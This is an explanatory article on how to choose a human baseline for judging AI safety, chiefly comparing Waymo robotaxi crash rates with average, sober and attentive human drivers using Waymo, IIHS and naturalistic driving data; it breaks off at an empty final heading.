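# Choosing a Human Baseline for Judging Whether an AI System Is Safe Enough

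## What it means to compare an AI system with people

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often judge their safety by comparing them with humans. A robotaxi company reports how often its cars injure someone and compares that rate with the rate for human drivers. A hospital checks whether software that reads mammograms misses more cancers than its radiologists do, and an employer may compare an AI assistant's mistakes with those of the staff who used to do the same paperwork. The human performance used in such a comparison is the human baseline. The reference group is the source of that performance, whether real drivers and doctors or a simulated ideal.

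Much of the vocabulary comes from road traffic. An automated driving system is software and hardware that does all the driving within set operating conditions. Its tasks include steering and accelerating, according to a UN News (2026) report on new United Nations vehicle rules. With driver assistance, a person remains responsible for the driving. A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds and weather for which its makers designed it or a regulator approved it. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen explain that a pilot decides not to fly in extreme weather, but a car with no driver has to detect when the rain has become too heavy and respond safely.

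### Five choices

Comparing an AI system with people requires choosing a reference group, an outcome (the event to count), an exposure (the amount of activity to divide by), an adjustment for differing conditions, and a rule that turns the result into a decision. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo, et al., 2026) gives a similar list for deployed AI of all kinds. It argues that evaluators should start with the claim they want to support and then ask what data would support it. Often the data come first, as when a regulator collects incident reports to spot defects and other people then read them as a ranking of companies.

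The usual human baseline for a self-driving car is the average driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that this average includes bad drivers, drunk drivers and many older cars with no safety technology. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a comparison with unimpaired drivers only. The "model driver" is stricter still, a statistical construction meant to represent someone "sober, rested, attentive, and cautious". Each stricter baseline excludes more of the worst driving, which lowers the human rate that the AI system has to beat.

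A fleet can have fewer deaths than human drivers but more scraped bumpers, or the reverse, so the comparison depends on how severe the counted outcomes are. Standards also differ in how they define harm. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, limits harm to physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also includes harm to property, the environment and animals. Under either definition, crash counts largely miss some safety problems. According to Koopman and Widen, San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its operations, and nobody could show definitively that any of them had hurt a person. An evaluator who counts injury crashes will miss most of these incidents, although delaying a fire engine is plainly a safety problem.

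**Exposure.** Raw failure counts mislead because a system that is used more has more chances to fail. US road deaths fell by about 12% between 1976 and 2024, from 44,525 to 39,345. But Americans drove far more in 2024, so deaths per 100 million miles fell by about 64%, from 3.35 to 1.20. These figures come from *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company whose crash record has supplied much of the evidence in this field. They point out that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires operators of automated driving systems to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from those reports alone.

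**Adjustment** means recalculating the human rate for the conditions in which the AI system actually worked. People drive at night, in snow, on bad roads and in old cars, and an automated fleet may avoid all of these. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine comparing a new car with the best safety equipment, on empty city streets in fair weather, with a baseline in which the average car is 12 years old and some of the drivers are impaired. Much of any gap would come from the roads, the weather and the equipment. Road type alone can hide a real difference in driving skill. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous class of road is about five times that on the safest. Not every difference should be adjusted away, however. Whether to exclude drunk drivers from the baseline is, as Koopman and Widen say,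 a policy question, and no statistical technique will settle it.

Comparing an AI system with people requires a decision rule that states what result counts as a pass. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two different rules in a single German regulation. One passage requires that an automated vehicle not significantly endanger people beyond the risk typical of local traffic. Another requires tests that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A system exactly as safe as human drivers would meet the first requirement and fail the second. The British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead requires safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers.

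### A worked example

An invented city makes the arithmetic concrete. Its human drivers have 40,000 injury crashes in 10 billion miles. A rate is the number of outcomes divided by the exposure, so the human rate is 4.0 injury crashes per million miles. An automated fleet has 30 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles, a rate of 3.0. The relative reduction is the difference as a share of the baseline:

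(4.0 − 3.0) ÷ 4.0 = 25%

With only 30 crashes, luck can noticeably affect the count. A fleet whose underlying safety never changed might have 24 crashes in one stretch of 10 million miles and 35 in the next. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the same study. For 30 crashes, the standard calculation for rare, independent events gives a range of about 20 to 43, or 2.0 to 4.3 crashes per million miles. The human rate of 4.0, which is nearly exact because it is based on 40,000 crashes, lies inside that range. The data so far are therefore consistent with the fleet being anywhere from half as dangerous as human drivers to slightly more dangerous.

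If the fleet drives 100 million miles and has 300 injury crashes, the rate is still 3.0, but the interval shrinks to between 2.7 and 3.4. The whole interval is below 4.0, so the operator can fairly say that its cars crash less often than the city's drivers.

But suppose researchers estimate a rate of 2.5 for the city's sober and attentive drivers. The same 300 crashes in 100 million miles would then put the fleet 20% above the baseline, and the whole interval would also be above it.

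Adjusting for road type can also change the verdict. Suppose the city's drivers crash 2 times per million miles on freeways and 6 times on ordinary streets, and drive half their miles on each, for an average of 4.0. If the fleet drove three quarters of its miles on freeways, the fair human rate for that mix is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.0, and the fleet's 25% advantage disappears.

| Baseline for a fleet with 3.0 injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Fleet compared with baseline | 95% confidence interval |
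|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the city | 4.0 | 25% lower | 16% to 33% lower |
| All drivers, on the fleet's mix of roads | 3.0 | no difference | 11% lower to 12% higher |
| Sober and attentive drivers, on the city's mix of roads | 2.5 | 20% higher | 7% to 34% higher |

The middle row also shows why a decision rule has to deal with uncertainty. A regulator who requires proof that the fleet is better than human drivers would reject it, while one who requires proof that it is worse would have no grounds to stop it. Both have read the data correctly, but they put the burden of proof in different places.

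### Positive risk balance

The best-known decision rule for automated vehicles is positive risk balance, which requires a system to cause no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces. Koopman and Widen trace it to Germany, where the federal transport minister appointed a commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rule 2 allows the state to license automated systems only if they are expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also called a positive balance of risks. Rule 3 adds that risks technology cannot remove don't justify keeping the systems off the road, provided the balance is fundamentally positive.

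Comparing a new system with the one it replaces is a more general idea. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents positive risk balance alongside the GAMAB rule (a French abbreviation meaning roughly "overall at least as good"), which requires any new system to at least match existing ones in safety and performance.

Definitions of positive risk balance differ on the choices already described. The German commission asked for less harm, whereas Koopman and Widen define the rule as no less safe than a human driver and ideally safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* reports that people usually state it in terms of death rates, and recommends including injuries and perhaps property damage. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* uses a state-of-the-art human-driven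 vehicle, which is a stricter baseline than the average car on the road because the average car may lack automatic emergency braking. A company that announces a positive risk balance therefore tells the public fairly little unless it also names the reference group and outcome it used.

The commission also did not offer the rule as a complete account of safety. Its rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, and forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who have no part in them. Koopman and Widen think industry discussion has tended to focus on the balance of risks and omit the other restrictions.

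### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People may call an AI system "safe" because it reduces harm compared with today, because it acted properly in a particular incident, or because its remaining risk is acceptable. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee that the system meets the others.

Positive risk balance compares the harm a system causes with the harm that occurs today. Scanlon and colleagues call this the "status quo" question and separate it from questions about what society expects of the technology. The average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, is a reasonable baseline here because all of them contribute to today's harm. But this reasoning depends on what the system replaces. If robotaxis draw passengers from buses and trains, which are far safer than human-driven cars, total harm can rise even if the robotaxis are as safe per mile as human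 drivers.

Courts decide negligence on the facts of a particular incident, asking whether the driver took the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. Someone with 40 years of clean driving who runs a red light drunk and hits another car is still guilty, though the record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen would hold a computer driver to the same standard, even one that had cut the death rate in half, but they acknowledge that the law here is unsettled. A system can also be in more crashes than human drivers without being at fault, as in their hypothetical robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human drivers, with the trailing driver at fault every time. They propose requiring a better-than-human record both for crashes that are the system's fault and for all crashes together.

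ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under society's moral concepts. Safety in this sense is relative, since some risk always remains. Nolte and colleagues found passages in the German regulation that, taken literally, require no danger at all, and they observe that this would prohibit automated vehicles.

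In practice the US regulator looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of crashes, and it has not historically weighed a vehicle's total risk against a human baseline. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman shows what this can miss by imagining a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old with a licence. There may be no defect to justify a recall, but the roads are more dangerous than before, because real drivers mostly grow older and more careful. In another thought experiment, automated cars cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school-zone crossing, killed by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject such a fleet and would be right to do so.

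He also says that he does not expect this to happen, and the example is not evidence of how real fleets distribute harm. But it shows that a fleet can save many lives overall and still produce a pattern of deaths that many people would find intolerable. Those who favour early deployment can reply that refusing the fleet would leave 30,000 more people dead each year, which is a serious objection. More driving data will not resolve this disagreement, because it is a moral one about whether fewer deaths in total can justify a worse distribution of them.

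Recent international rules use more than one of the three questions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the draft a United Nations working party adopted in January 2026 requires an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer that shows only a lower crash rate than the average driver's meets neither requirement.

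## The average driver: building a crash-rate benchmark

No agency publishes a crash rate for the average driver that is directly comparable to a robotaxi's. Researchers build one from public records by combining police crash reports with government estimates of how far people drive. Agencies collect both for other purposes, and researchers' choices in combining them can change the human rate severalfold. Waymo has published the most detailed benchmark, partly because other operators release little or no mileage data.

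### Counting crashes and miles

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, when Waymo's cars had driven 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They divided the number of police-reported crashes in 2022 in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles by miles driven, using Federal Highway Administration data. They counted only the crashes and miles of passenger vehicles on surface streets, because the robotaxis were passenger vehicles that stayed off freeways.

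Local records matter because crash rates vary widely between cities. Phoenix drivers were in 1.24 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, and San Francisco drivers were in 3.98. The national figure was 1.21, so a national benchmark would have been far too strict for a fleet working in San Francisco.

Waymo's crash data come from reports filed under the Standing General Order, the federal rule that requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police databases don't count such cars as crashed vehicles. It counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including cyclists and people in other cars, and includes crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

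A human benchmark can count crashes or crashed vehicles, and the two rates differ because a crash usually involves more than one vehicle. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or 1 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the operator records one crash in 100 miles because it doesn't count the other car's miles. An analyst who compares that rate with 0.5 will wrongly conclude that the robotaxi is twice as dangerous as a human driver. Its rate actually matches the human rate of 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

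Crashes and crashed vehicles are easy to confuse because official summaries tend to list only crashes. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's comparisons use crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers, although it usually calls the result a crash rate.

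### Two adjustments that raise the human rate

Many drivers don't report their crashes to the police, but robotaxi operators have to report almost all of theirs, and their cars' sensors detect contacts that a person might miss or ignore. A federal study that combined police records, insurance data and a national telephone survey estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, the full number is the recorded number divided by 0.68, which raises the human rate by nearly half. For San Francisco, the correction increased the 2022 injury rate from 3.98 to 5.82.

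This correction is probably the least certain number in the benchmark. It is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting habits may differ between cities and that a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate. Waymo applies it to the "any injury" outcome but not to serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reported through June 2026 would be about 74%.

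A second adjustment deals with location inside a city. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is mostly the dense districts, and dense districts have more crashes per mile. In October 2024 Waymo began dividing each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the robotaxis' share of miles there:

adjusted human rate = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

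Waymo (2025) reports the effect on its data through July 2024. The human rate for injury crashes rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The human rate rose 18% for airbag crashes and 22% for all police-reported crashes.

Both adjustments make Waymo look better, so they should be checked, but that is not a reason to reject them. People who drive in downtown San Francisco crash more often than people in the suburbs, so a robotaxi that works downtown should be compared with the downtown rate. If the 29% still held in 2026, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly two thirds without either adjustment.

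Crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo would like to adjust for this, but the government mileage figures are annual averages and can't be reweighted by hour.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. Waymo publishes the reduction for each outcome and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the underlying crash counts. The intervals here are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the standard method for rare events, treating the human rate as exact.

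| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Treating the human rate as exact has little effect on the interval, because the human crash counts are so large. In a test with an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes, Waymo found that the interval barely changed once the human data covered more than 100 million miles. Nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes. But the intervals reflect only random variation, so an error in the underreporting correction or a badly matched set of roads would shift the whole interval without widening it.

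The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is the most striking figure, but it is based on the least data. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so three occurred, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Two more would have lowered the reduction to 91%, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the finding that the rate is much lower than the human one is fairly secure.

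The counting rule for this outcome also differs slightly for human and Waymo crashes. A human crash qualifies if police coded an injury as incapacitating or fatal. A Waymo crash qualifies if Waymo listed the injury as serious or fatal in its federal report and the police report confirms it. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report before publication. A crash that Waymo listed as moderate and police coded as incapacitating could therefore go uncounted, and one missing case would noticeably change a total of three. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate outcome, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

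When Waymo had logged 22 million driverless miles, transport experts told NBC Bay Area that it might be too early for firm conclusions. That caution mostly no longer applies to injury crashes. The reduction in these crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 82% at 220 million miles, and the figure was unchanged three months later.

**By city.** The reductions in injury crashes range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

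| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62% to 78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74% to 95% |

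Waymo's rate varies fairly little across cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The size of Waymo's advantage therefore differs between cities mostly because the benchmark does, and any doubt about the San Francisco benchmark also applies to the 90%. San Francisco also accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious-injury crashes that Waymo would have had at the human rate.

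Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes (72 expected), 7 with pedestrians (93), 9 with cyclists (65), and 8 with motorcyclists (43). The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, at 48% (88 against 169 expected), and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the automated driving system had removed most of the crashes it could prevent alone, because even a car that never runs a red light can be hit from behind.

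**Outcomes that Waymo no longer features.** The 2023 paper found a 55% reduction in police-reported crashes. For crashes with any property damage, it found a significant decrease in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others. Waymo's follow-up paper, covering 56.7 million miles, focused on serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. In June 2025 Waymo removed police-reported crashes from its main results page but kept them in the downloads. That September it announced that it would stop comparing property-damage crashes.

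The company had good reasons for dropping these outcomes, even though they were the ones on which it had looked weakest. California's police records miss many minor crashes, and new federal rules require operators to report only some kinds of minor crash, a selection that no source of human crash data matches. The property-damage benchmark was also close to useless before the change. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues had one human estimate of 10.5 crashes per million miles, from corrected police records, and another of 64.9, from instrumented cars used mostly for ride-hailing. The same robotaxi fleet could look terrible or excellent depending on which estimate was used.

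### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares robotaxi and human crashes without using either of Waymo's adjustments. Waymo estimates how many human crashes were never reported to the police and adds them to the human total. The IIHS researchers instead left the human records unchanged and excluded any robotaxi crash that a person would not have reported.

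They started with 1,692 federal reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024 by all operators of highly automated vehicles. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed about a quarter of these because the car was off the public road, a person had been driving for some time, or the event was not really a crash, such as a parking gate coming down on the car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried costly sensors and a company name. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion.

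They judged 80 of the 736 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

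The result depends heavily on which crashes are judged reportable. The sample included 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Counting them all would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that Teoh and colleagues were confident about would give 0.5, which is 88% below it. They name this subjectivity as perhaps the main limitation of their study. They checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal reports, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of the rest. These shares fall in the expected order, but they also suggest that the study counted some Waymo crashes that never reached the police, which would make its estimate of Waymo's advantage cautious.

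The study also separates crashes by who hit whom. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, but this difference is not statistically significant.

Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles. The true Austin rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

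### Why San Francisco gives two answers

One study can report a 35% reduction and another a 90% reduction mostly because the studies measured different outcomes and used different human drivers as the baseline.

The 35% is based on 25 Waymo crashes and covers all crashes that someone would report to the police, including those that only damaged property. Its confidence interval is about 4% to 58%. In the IIHS data for San Francisco, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles, 76% fewer than the 1.27 for human drivers. Counting only injury crashes therefore closes most of the gap.

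Police records help explain why the choice of outcome matters so much in San Francisco. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes around the city involved an injury or a death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is more plausibly because many minor crashes never enter the records, as Waymo says of California in general, than because San Francisco's crashes are so much more harmful. Arizona also requires a report at $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000. Leaving out minor crashes lowers the human rate for all crashes but has little effect on the injury rate.

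The human drivers also covered a different area. Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco itself during the study period, while the IIHS comparison uses the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places where crash rates are lower on average. The 2023 Waymo paper gives a police-reported crash rate of 5.86 per million miles for San Francisco County, against 2.40 for the wider area in the IIHS study. With the county rate as the baseline, the 35% reduction would become about 73%, in line with the reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

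Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 through June 2026 can be set against each version of the human rate in turn.

| Human injury crash rate for San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Reduction at Waymo's rate of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, wider urban area, 2022 to 2024 | 1.27 | 47% |
| Police-reported, county only, 2022 | 3.98 | 83% |
| County, corrected for unreported crashes, 2022 | 5.82 | 88% |
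| Waymo's current benchmark, weighted to where its cars drive | 6.71 | 90% |

The first two rows are biased against Waymo because its count includes injuries that nobody reported to the police. The years also differ, so the steps between rows are approximate. The choice of area changes the result far more than the two adjustments that critics might suspect more. Teoh and colleagues defend the wider area as reasonable and much easier to define, since federal mileage data come in that form. But the county is the better match for judging Waymo in San Francisco, and a reduction in injury crashes of between 80% and 90% looks more credible than the lower figures.

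### The case for the average driver

The best argument for this baseline is that it measures whether robotaxis reduce the harm that a city's drivers, good and bad, cause today. Safety researchers evaluated electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking the same way, by checking whether vehicles with the technology crashed less than the existing fleet. They counted the lives stability control saved without requiring it to outperform an ideal driver.

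The average-driver benchmark is also practical, because police crash records and mileage estimates exist almost everywhere in the United States and anyone can use them to repeat the calculation. The alternatives require mileage data that are hard to get. To calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, for example, a researcher has to know how many miles sober people drive in a given city, and no public source has that figure.

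Both Waymo and the IIHS researchers limit what they claim on this basis. Waymo says its crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are "safe enough". It judges that before each release through a separate body of tests and arguments called a safety case. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people have does not alone make a deployment safe, because the comparison is with how people drive, not how well they could. David Harkey, the institute's president, was more direct, calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

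### Mileage, empty cars, freeways and software

The IIHS study counted crashes independently, but it had to use Waymo's own mileage figures to calculate crash rates. An accidental error in those figures would have to be very large to erase Waymo's advantage. With 183 injury crashes, Waymo's rate would equal its human benchmark only if the fleet had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. Waymo also publishes its miles for each half-square-mile cell, which gives outsiders something to check.

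Operators also supply the crash reports. The law requires them to report crashes, but their reports can still be incomplete. In 2024 federal regulators announced a consent order with Cruise, then a robotaxi rival of Waymo, which had failed to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian. Waymo responds that the regulator can investigate inconsistent reports and that its own sensors make missed crashes unlikely.

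More seriously, the public can't compare companies because they report mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate for them. They want federal regulators to require companies to report mileage by month, by place and by whether a person was supervising. Harkey said the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand.

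**Empty vehicles.** Part of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from cars being empty, not from driving skill. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Of the crashes with an empty car, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with people on board.

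Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is strong evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, though they could still explain part of it. As Teoh and colleagues point out, empty seats are also a real benefit for the city, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it. With an injury-crash rate 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

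The benchmark covers only surface streets. The researchers removed freeway crashes, which made up 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so these results don't measure how its cars perform at freeway speeds.

Even on surface streets, Waymo's crashes and human crashes happened under different conditions. In the IIHS study, about 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits above 45, but at least a fifth of the human crashes did. Crashes on fast roads cause worse injuries, so some of Waymo's advantage in severity may come from avoiding those roads. Waymo may also drive more at night, which would work against it, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human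 crashes. On the other hand, as of 2023 its cars did not operate in heavy rain or thick fog. Without mileage for each of these conditions, nobody can calculate the net effect of these differences.

**Pooled software versions.** Waymo pools miles from every version of its software since 2020. It argues that researchers studying a safety technology routinely pool different versions, and even different manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Recent versions also dominate the total, since the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

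But a six-year average can't show whether last month's update made the cars worse. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about two serious-injury crashes in 10 million miles. A new software version would have to drive about 17 million miles without one before the data could show, at the usual 95% standard, that it has fewer of these crashes than human drivers. The mid-2026 fleet drives that far in about a month, but reaching a conclusion would take longer if the new version had any such crashes. Until then, the public is relying on Waymo's tests before release. The six-year record is evidence that those tests have worked so far, but it doesn't establish that the current software is 82% safer.

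### The RAVE checklist

Early comparisons of automated and human driving often mixed up reporting thresholds, road types or units, and some made robotaxis look far more dangerous than human drivers as a result. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is meant to prevent this. Teoh and colleagues describe it as a detailed list of the challenges in such studies and ways to overcome them. One of its main recommendations is to reconcile what robotaxi operators report with what human drivers report. It also recommends aligning the two datasets as closely as the sources allow.

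The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because miles per crash distorts comparisons. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where humans drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where humans drive 250,000. Both systems drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

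The checklist has affected how crashes are counted. Waymo's original results page left out crashes in which the federal report listed an injury's severity as unknown. After outsiders wrote in with questions, the company included them, citing the checklist, and added five earlier crashes to its injury count. It also added one in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless machine slid into a Waymo car, because human crash databases would count that as an injury crash. The IIHS researchers also cited the checklist when they counted their "maybe" cases against Waymo.

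Waymo employees and two of the three IIHS researchers helped write the checklist, so agreement between the two groups' studies is not fully independent confirmation. Waymo says work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Such a standard would make it harder to publish a careless comparison, but careful comparisons could still disagree. Both groups drew on the checklist and still chose human baselines for San Francisco that differ by a factor of five.

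## Sober drivers, professional drivers and drivers of newer cars

A city's average crash rate includes drunk and tired drivers as well as sober, rested ones. Goodall (2021) wrote in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that an automated vehicle that only matches the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober". He thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a vehicle that crashes as often as a person who sometimes breaks the law. But he concedes that society seems to accept some of this risk, since new cars didn't have to come with speed governors or alcohol detectors.

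### Calculating a sober-driver rate

Nobody measures the crash rate of sober drivers directly, but simple algebra extracts it from the average. Let A be the average crash rate, S the sober rate, p the share of miles that drunk people drive, and r the number of times more often they crash per mile. The average is then a weighted sum of the two groups:

A = (1 − p) × S + p × r × S

S = A ÷ (1 + p × (r − 1))

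Goodall uses an average of 20.2 crashes per million miles, from a study that put cameras in ordinary people's cars. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk drivers crash ten times as often as sober ones.

| Assumed share of miles driven drunk | Sober crashes per million miles | Reduction from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19.3 | 4% |
| 1% | 18.5 | 8% |
| 2% | 17.1 | 15% |
| 4% | 14.9 | 26% |

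The answer depends heavily on the first column. Goodall points out that US crash records include blood alcohol, but no agency collects it for trips that end safely.

A second route avoids most of the problem. If c is the share of crashed vehicles whose own driver was drunk, then

S = A × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose drunk drivers account for 30% of the vehicles in a city's fatal crashes. If they drive 1% of the miles, the sober rate of fatal crashes per mile is 29% below the average. If they drive 4% of the miles, it is 27% below. The implied relative risk of drunk driving changes much more, from about 42 to about 10. An evaluator with good crash records therefore needs only a rough estimate of drunk mileage to calculate the sober rate, as long as that mileage is a small share of the total.

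This doesn't work for distraction, because people are distracted so much of the time they drive. In Goodall's data, drivers were distracted in 68.3% of crashes and 51.9% of ordinary driving, which puts the crash rate of undistracted drivers about 34% below the average. If drivers were actually distracted in 40% of ordinary driving, the gap would be 47%, and at 60% it would be 21%.

### What in-car cameras recorded

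These figures come from a naturalistic driving study, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and record their everyday driving. The largest such study, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, followed more than 3,500 US drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Analysts watched video of 905 crashes and 19,732 short stretches of crash-free driving, and coded both for signs of impairment, distraction and error. The crash-free clips show how common these are in ordinary driving, information that police records lack.

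Goodall combined the study's risk estimates with an overall crash rate that other researchers had weighted to match the ages of US drivers.

| Driving | Crashes per million miles | Reduction from all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | – |
| Sober | 20.1 | 0.5% |
| Rested | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| Cautious | 14.8 | 27% |
| Attentive | 13.5 | 33% |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 13.5 | 33% |
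| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | 67% |

Surprisingly, attention accounts for nearly all of the difference and sobriety for almost none. If drunk drivers crash ten times as often, a gap of 0.5% means the volunteers drove drunk for only about one mile in 1,800. People who agree to a camera in the car probably drink and drive less than the public does. The study also counted low-speed bumps that did no damage, so its crash rate is about ten times the national rate in police records. Alcohol probably matters much more in crashes that injure or kill.

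The 33% is also uncertain because only about 111 of the 905 crashes happened while the driver was doing everything right, so chance alone could move the rate by nearly a fifth in either direction. People driving with a child in the back crashed only half as often as these "model" drivers, so model drivers in this sense are not the safest on the road.

Waymo would still have a lower injury crash rate after either adjustment. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes against the average driver would shrink to about 73% against a driver who crashes 33% less, if the 33% also holds for injury crashes. Sober drivers would match Waymo's rate only if drunk drivers accounted for roughly 82% of the human-driven vehicles in injury crashes.

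### The drivers a robotaxi replaces

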